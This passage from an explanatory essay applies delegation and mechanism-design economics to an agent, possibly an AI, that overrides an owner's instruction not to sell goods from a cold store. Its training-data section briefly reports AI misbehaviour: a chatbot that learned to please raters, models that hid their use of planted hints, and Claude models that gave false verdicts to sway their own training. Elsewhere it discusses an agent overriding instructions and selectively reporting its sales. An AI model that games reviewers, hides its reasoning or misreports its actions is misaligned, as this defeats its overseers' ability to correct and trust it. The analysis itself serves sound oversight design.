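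The principal also needs many cases to tell a good agent from a mediocre one. Suppose 90% of a good agent's overrides are justified, and 70% of a mediocre agent's. If she reviews 20 overrides and calls the agent good when at least 17 were justified, she will wrongly reject a good agent about 13% of the time and wrongly accept a mediocre one about 11% of the time. Cutting both errors to around 5% takes about 40 cases. An agent that sells only when two independent alarms sound will make about 20 sales in 1,000 weeks, so collecting enough cases for even the smaller review would take about 19 years.

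She can pool her records with those of other owners who use the same AI system, as long as their stores and instructions are similar. She can also test the agent on invented breakdowns, where she knows the right answer and can run hundreds of cases in a day. But as with a rerun, the agent may recognise the tests.

A larger sample won't help if somebody has selected the cases. Suppose the agent made 36 sales and reported only the 30 that were justified. The true rate of bad overrides is 17%, but the owner sees none. To avoid this, she should list the sales from the buyer's receipts or her stock records instead of the agent's reports.

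### Cases in which the agent wrongly obeyed

Even a complete list of overrides leaves out the times when the agent should have overridden her instructions and didn't. An agent that never sells, whatever the alarms show, will have no bad overrides on its list. But over 1,000 weeks, it will leave her 985 worse off than an agent that sells on two independent alarms when it can't reach her and has no better option.

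If she looks for these failures by counting spoiled loads, she will find about 20 with the timid agent. In about 18 of those weeks, both alarms had sounded, so the agent had good reason to sell. In the other two, at most one alarm had sounded, and holding the goods was reasonable. She will also miss two or three weeks in which both alarms sounded and the agent made the same poor decision to hold, but the goods survived because the refrigeration was fine.

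Reviewing a random selection of weeks is fairer but inefficient. If she picks 50 of the 1,000 weeks, she can expect only one in which both alarms sounded, and there is about a 35% chance of getting none. With the alarm log, she can find all 20 or so directly. In general, she needs a list of the occasions that called for a decision, drawn from a source other than the agent's decisions.

For each of those weeks, she should ask what the agent did besides holding the goods. It may have been right not to sell, for instance because its developer's rules forbid it to act alone against an instruction, but that wouldn't excuse it for failing to ring her or for leaving the neighbour's empty store unused. If the alarms sounded and the agent never opened the readings, it failed in a different way, even if it can honestly say that it had no new information.

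## Using the verdict to approve, correct and rewrite instructions

An agent that expects a review will choose differently because of it. If the owner decides what to do about unjustified sales only after one has happened, her decision cannot influence that sale. She should therefore set the consequences when she gives the instruction.

### Fees and audits

Suppose the agent in the cold store earns a commission of 20 if it sells, and it cares as much about the owner's money as about its own. A sale is worth $100p - 40$ to her on average, so the agent values it at $100p - 20$ and sells once $p$ exceeds 0.2. It would sell after a single alarm, when $p$ is 0.28, and lose her 12 on average. More generally, if the agent gains $b$ from a sale and expects it to bring $c$ in fees and penalties, it sells when

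$$p > \frac{40 - b + c}{100}$$

She can restore the threshold of 0.4 by charging the agent a fee of 20 for every override. But the fee has to match the agent's bias. If she charged the same fee to an agent with no commission, it would wait until $p$ exceeded 0.6. At $p = 0.55$, it would hold the goods even though she would gain 15 by selling them.

An audit can avoid this problem because it penalises only unjustified sales. For simplicity, a sale counts as justified if the agent couldn't reach her and $p$ was above 0.4. If she audits one sale in ten and charges 200 for each unjustified one she finds, an unjustified sale costs the agent 20 on average and a justified one costs it nothing.

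That assumes the audits are accurate. If they wrongly condemn 20% of justified sales, the agent loses an average of $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 200 = 4$ on a justified sale, so an unbiased agent waits until $p$ exceeds 0.44 before selling.

| Consequence of selling | Biased agent sells when $p$ is above | Unbiased agent sells when $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fee of 20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
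| Accurate audit | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Audit that condemns 20% of justified sales | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Audit that also misses 20% of unjustified sales | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Moving the threshold to 0.44 does little harm. At worst, the agent holds goods when selling them would have gained her 4. Two independent alarms still take $p$ well past the threshold. But if she raised the penalty above 2,400 without making the audits more accurate, even an unbiased agent would no longer sell after two alarms.

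Audits also cost money. If each one costs 30, checking one sale in ten costs an average of 3 per sale. She could check one in a hundred and charge the agent 2,000, which would deter it equally well on average, but only if it could pay. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), which models a principal who hires language models, mentions random checking as a possible extension and notes that an agent may misbehave if it expects few checks. In the paper's main model, the principal always pays a fixed cost to verify the work. That cost doesn't change the best contract unless it is so high that hiring a language model isn't worthwhile.

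### Limiting what the agent may choose

The owner may be unable to charge the agent anything. The economist Bengt Holmström began the formal study of this problem in 1977. In his model, the agent knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different, and the principal can't pay it to act as she wants. She can only decide which actions to allow.

In the cold store, suppose some of the 100 crates have become too warm to keep, and only the agent can see how many. Any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the agent always wants to sell 20 more than it should. The owner's loss is the square of the error, so selling 20 too many gives a loss of 400. Her best limit is 80 crates, because the limit affects the agent's choice only when at least 60 crates are warm, and in those cases the right number to sell averages 80.

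This limit still lets the agent sell 20 too many when fewer than 60 crates are warm. The owner accepts that loss because a stricter limit would also stop sales she wants. Holmström found that the agent should get more freedom when it is better informed, at least if the permitted choices form an unbroken range. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that such a range is the best rule if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

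Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, apply similar reasoning to a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. She also expects to learn something, such as how much she needs the money now, that should affect her decision. Her present self is the principal and her later self is the agent. Once the later self knows its need, $\theta$, it maximises

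$$\theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$$

where $U(c)$ is the benefit of spending $c$ now, $W(k)$ is the benefit of keeping $k$ for later, and $\beta$ is at most 1. The present self would make the same choice with $\beta = 1$, so a low $\beta$ means strong temptation.

With only two possible needs, the person should let her later self respond to its need if $\beta$, the weight that self puts on the future, is above the ratio of the smaller need to the larger. For needs of 0.8 and 1.2, the ratio is about 0.67. A later self with a $\beta$ of 0.75 should therefore have some choice, but one with a $\beta$ of 0.6 should get a fixed budget, because it would claim the larger need too often. For a continuous range of needs, the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving.

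By the same comparison, the owner should let the agent respond to breakdowns if they make a large difference to what it should do and its bias is small. If its bias is large compared with what it might learn, a flat ban is better.

Amador and colleagues concluded that, with two possible needs, the best rule never requires anyone to waste money. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility*, corrected this by showing that the best rule can include waste. A principal who can't charge a fee may therefore still want to make some choices tiresome. In Ambrus and Egorov's (2009) *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, the principal requires pointless paperwork for certain actions. She bears this burden indirectly, because the agent won't accept the job unless it is worth the trouble. The owner could similarly require a long report before any sale, preferably one she can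 use in her review.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets someone depart from a rule in exceptional circumstances. In Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps inflation low, but the banker responds too weakly to economic shocks. The government can dismiss the banker but suffers a loss if it does, so it is willing to act only after a large shock. The banker can foresee this and moves policy toward what the government wants when a shock is extreme.

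In Lohmann's model the principal overrides the agent, the reverse of the cold store case. In both, the cost of overriding reserves the escape clause for serious cases. An unbiased agent that has to pay 20 to use the clause won't sell for an average gain of less than 20.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit to Holmström's problem. The principal can pay to learn exactly what the agent knows. If the audit is cheap enough, her best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose anything up to the threshold, or ask for an audit and then do whatever it finds to be right.

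Suppose an engineer can count the warm crates, but doing so adds 100 to the owner's losses, as much as a mistake of 10 crates would. The best rule of this form lets the agent sell up to 10 crates without a check and requires an engineer's check for more.

| Rule | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|
| Sell nothing | 3,333 |
| Sell as many as the agent likes | 347 |
| Sell up to 80 | 293 |
| Have the engineer check every time | 100 |
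| Sell up to 10, or more after a check | 93 |

The agent asks for a check whenever more than 10 crates are warm, because it then prefers selling the right number to selling only 10. Letting it sell a few crates without a check saves the cost of some checks. Halac and Yared prove more generally that a principal should never audit every case, however cheap an audit is.

If audits are more expensive, the best rule may be to audit only medium-sized requests and let larger ones through unchecked. This saves on audits, but the principal has to allow choices she knows are inefficient and may want to change once she sees them. Halac and Yared find that if she can't commit to leaving them alone, a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

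### When the owner can't promise to respect the decision

An owner with the right to cancel a sale may cancel it even after telling her agent to decide. In *Delegation without Commitment*, Baker and Kornhauser (2017) study a principal who can't commit to upholding her agent's decisions. Their main example is an appeal court reviewing a trial court. Both courts can read a disputed contract, but only the trial judge saw the witness testify.

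In their model, one fact, $x$, is visible to both sides, and another, $y$, only to the agent. Each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The principal wants to approve a claim if $x + y > 1$. A conscientious agent decides as she would if she knew both facts, but a biased one looks only at whether $y$ is above ½. If the agent is conscientious with probability $\mu$, she upholds every decision for which $x$ lies between $a$ and $1-a$, where

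$$a = \frac{\sqrt{1-\mu}}{2\left(1+\sqrt{1-\mu}\right)}$$

If the principal is 75% sure that the agent is conscientious, she upholds whatever it decides in two thirds of cases. Even if she knows that it is biased, she does so in half of all cases. The visible fact is inconclusive in those cases, so replacing the agent's decision with her own guess would do more harm than the agent's bias.

Outside that range, a surprising decision raises a red flag, and she sometimes reverses it. She has to do this often enough to stop the agent from taking advantage of her. If a reversal deprives the agent of a gain of $d$ and also costs it $k$, for example in reputation, the required probability is

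$$\frac{d}{d+k}$$

In the cold store, the agent is tempted by a commission of 20, which it loses if the principal cancels the sale. If a cancellation also takes 20 from its reputation, the agent must expect her to cancel half of its suspicious sales to be deterred. If the reputation loss is 180, one in ten is enough. The lost commission and reputation then total 200, the same as the penalty in the audit.

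A biased agent that will decide another case later may behave well in the first to keep its freedom in the second. The principal should give the agent more freedom at the start, partly to find out whether it is biased. If she reverses a decision and then learns that the agent was right, she should give it more freedom next time.

Baker and Kornhauser also find that a good decision doesn't always deserve a reward. If a biased agent would have made the same decision, the principal learns nothing new from its success. For example, the owner learns little about her agent from a week in which no alarm sounds and the agent leaves the goods alone.

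In the model, a failure reveals much more about the agent than a success does, because a conscientious agent always decides correctly, so one bad decision proves bias. The owner shouldn't infer bias from one bad decision, because even a careful agent will sometimes sell sound goods after two false alarms.

### Reviews that make judgement worse

A well-meaning agent may ignore good evidence if it can't show that evidence to a reviewer. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2021), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, study an agent that has two signals about a risky project, only one of which a court can verify. If the project fails, the court uses the verifiable signal to judge whether the agent was biased and decides how much to punish it. Doctors face a similar problem when a test result in the file conflicts with their own examination of the patient.

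Better verifiable information can make matters worse. Suppose the alarm is silent but the crates feel warm, which puts $p$ at 0.55. A sale then gains the owner 15 on average. She can check the alarm log later but not how the crates felt, so she penalises any sale of sound goods made while the alarm was silent. The agent faces a 45% chance of the penalty and will still sell if the penalty is below about 33. If another agent cares only about its commission of 20, it takes a penalty of just over 20 to stop it from selling when the alarm is silent and the crates are cool. A penalty of 25 therefore works for both agents.

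Then she buys a better alarm. Its silence is stronger evidence that the refrigeration works, so $p$ is only 0.45 for equally warm crates. A sale now gains her 5 on average, and the chance of a penalty has risen to 55%. The honest agent will sell only if the penalty is below about 9. That is far too low to deter the other agent, so no single penalty works for both any more.

Kuvalekar and colleagues find that better records can do harm, not that they always do. In their model, better unverifiable information always helps, because it makes a well-meaning agent more confident when the agent has good reason to act. The owner could also make some of the unverifiable evidence verifiable by putting a recording thermometer among the crates.

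An agent may also investigate its principal's beliefs instead of the facts, as a 1993 article by Prendergast shows, according to Kuvalekar and colleagues. Suppose the agent's inspection of the compressor gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the owner's impression is right 70% of the time. If she rewards the agent for agreeing with her, an honest report earns the reward $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$ of the time. An agent that finds out her impression and repeats it always earns the reward. She then hears her own opinion instead of the agent's more accurate one. To avoid this, she should keep her view to herself until the agent has recorded its estimate.

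Kuvalekar and colleagues report Prat's 2005 finding that information about the consequences of an agent's actions is beneficial, while information about the actions themselves is harmful. In the cold store, a well-informed agent would hold the goods in most weeks, because the refrigeration usually works. If the owner sees only whether the agent sold, the agent can look well informed by always holding, even when it has good evidence of a breakdown. If she also learns whether the goods would have spoiled, ignoring that evidence will hurt the agent's reputation.

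But she shouldn't punish the agent for one unlucky sale, which would bring back the problem with the alarm log.

*A Theory of Claim Resolution*, a preliminary draft by Baker and Kornhauser (2019), gives a principal reason to worry about making an agent timid. It compares a timid agent, which gives too little weight to what it alone knows, with an overconfident one, which gives it too much. If both disagree with the principal equally often, she does better with the overconfident agent. Its decisions reveal more of what she can't see, while the timid agent's mostly repeat what she already knows. She can also reverse the overconfident agent's decisions when the facts she can see are clear.

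That result depends on her power to reverse decisions. It supports giving a confident agent some freedom to make sales that she can cancel within two days, but it is a much weaker argument for that freedom when the buyer takes the crates and she can't get them back.

### When verdicts become training data

A fee influences a human agent only if the agent expects it, but a developer can change an AI system by training it on verdicts, even if the system expects nothing. Training makes behavior that scored well more likely. If reviewers approve a sale because its report is persuasive, the system may learn to write persuasive reports rather than when to sell.

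When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, it learned to please customers in this way. Verdicts given with hindsight would expose a false report, but they could also reward or penalize the agent for luck.

Mistaken verdicts can also train an agent never to act. Suppose an approved sale scores 1, a condemned sale scores −5, and holding the goods scores 0. If reviewers wrongly condemn one justified sale in five, justified sales score an average of

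$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2$$

Training on these scores favours holding the goods even when both alarms have sounded. A developer can reduce the problem by making the penalty smaller, and by scoring the times the agent wrongly held the goods as well as the times it sold them. More data won't fix it, because a larger sample only estimates the same misleading average more precisely.

A verdict is probably more useful for training if it includes reasons, since Anthropic's training against blackmail worked much better when the examples included the model's reasoning. In the cold store example, "unjustified, because one alarm makes a breakdown only 28% likely" explains what was wrong with the sale. "Unjustified" alone could equally teach the agent to avoid all sales or to avoid reporting them.

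A developer should be careful about rewarding the agent's written reasoning just because a reviewer likes it. Models that learned to use planted hints for reward seldom mentioned the hints, and an agent could likewise learn to follow its commission while writing about alarms.

If the reviewer is another AI system, it may also give false verdicts to influence the training, as some Claude models did in Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment. A developer can test for this by telling the reviewer in some trials that its verdicts will become training data, saying nothing about their use in others, and comparing the verdicts.

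None of these experiments trained a model on verdicts about overrides, so they show how such training could go wrong, but not how often it would. But a mistaken verdict matters more than it would with a human agent, because many owners may use the same model. A mistake about one store could affect what the agent does in all their stores.

### Choosing what to change

An owner who rents a model from a developer usually can't retrain it herself, but she can change its instructions, its incentives and what it may do without asking. She decides separately whether to ratify the sale. The best response for the future depends on what the review found.

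| What the review found | What she should change |
|---|---|
| The agent judged well, and she would want another sale in the same situation | Write an exception into the ban |
| The agent judged well, but the alarms shared a fault | Repair the alarms and leave the agent's discretion as it was |
| The agent overestimated what one alarm meant | Give it the correct error rates and keep the ban |
| The commission influenced the sale | Remove the commission, or charge a fee that offsets it |
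| The agent had good evidence but never tried to ring her | Require a call before any emergency sale |

She shouldn't widen or narrow the agent's discretion because of one result. If it handles several difficult cases well, she could let it sell a few crates without asking and require an engineer's check for more. If it breaks the ban to earn a commission, she has good reason to require her approval for every sale, at least until she has removed the commission. Narrowing its discretion won't help if the cause was a faulty alarm, since it would still get the same bad readings.

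An exception is worth writing if she expects to need it again. Selling only on two independent alarms gains her about 985 over 1,000 weeks, or roughly 1 a week. If drafting the exception takes effort worth 20 to her, the gain makes up for that in about 20 weeks. The exception is also easier to write after a review, because she has already worked out what the agent should have done.

Germany's budget rules are an example of a rewritten exception. Halac and Yared recount that until 2010, the rules allowed temporary departures for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later wording is narrower, applying to natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. It also requires parliament to approve each use of the clause, along with a plan to pay off the extra debt.

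### Rewriting the ban on selling

The owner's original instruction was:

> Sell nothing before I return.

After reviewing a justified sale, she could replace it with:

> Sell nothing before I return, except to save the goods from a breakdown when both alarms have sounded and the separate thermometer shows that the crates are warming. Ring me first and send me the readings. If I say no, hold the goods. While you wait for my answer, move as many crates as you can to the neighbour's store, at up to 0.4 a crate. If I haven't answered when the buyer has to leave, you may sell the crates you couldn't move. Get a right to cancel if you can. Tell me at once what you sold, the price and any commission. This exception ends when the refrigeration works again. If you see any other reason to sell, ask me, and hold the goods until I answer.

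Above 0.4 a crate, moving the goods would be worse for her than selling them. The separate thermometer protects her against a fault that sets off both alarms. She has also specified what her silence means, both in a breakdown and in all other cases, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

A sale that meets these conditions is no longer an override, because she has permitted it. A sale after one alarm is now harder to defend. Under the old ban, the agent could argue that she had never thought about breakdowns, but she has since considered them and chosen to require more evidence.

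Before relying on the new wording, she should try it on some cases. The agent must hold the goods if there is only one alarm, or if there are two but the crates are cold. If she answers the telephone and says no, it must obey even if it thinks she is wrong. If her agent is an AI system, she can run these cases and Thursday's saved inputs through it to see whether it interprets the wording as she does.

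She may also find new gaps in the wording. It sets no minimum price, so a buyer who guesses that the refrigeration has failed could offer 5 for the whole load. Before she leaves again, she has to tell the agent whether to accept such an offer.
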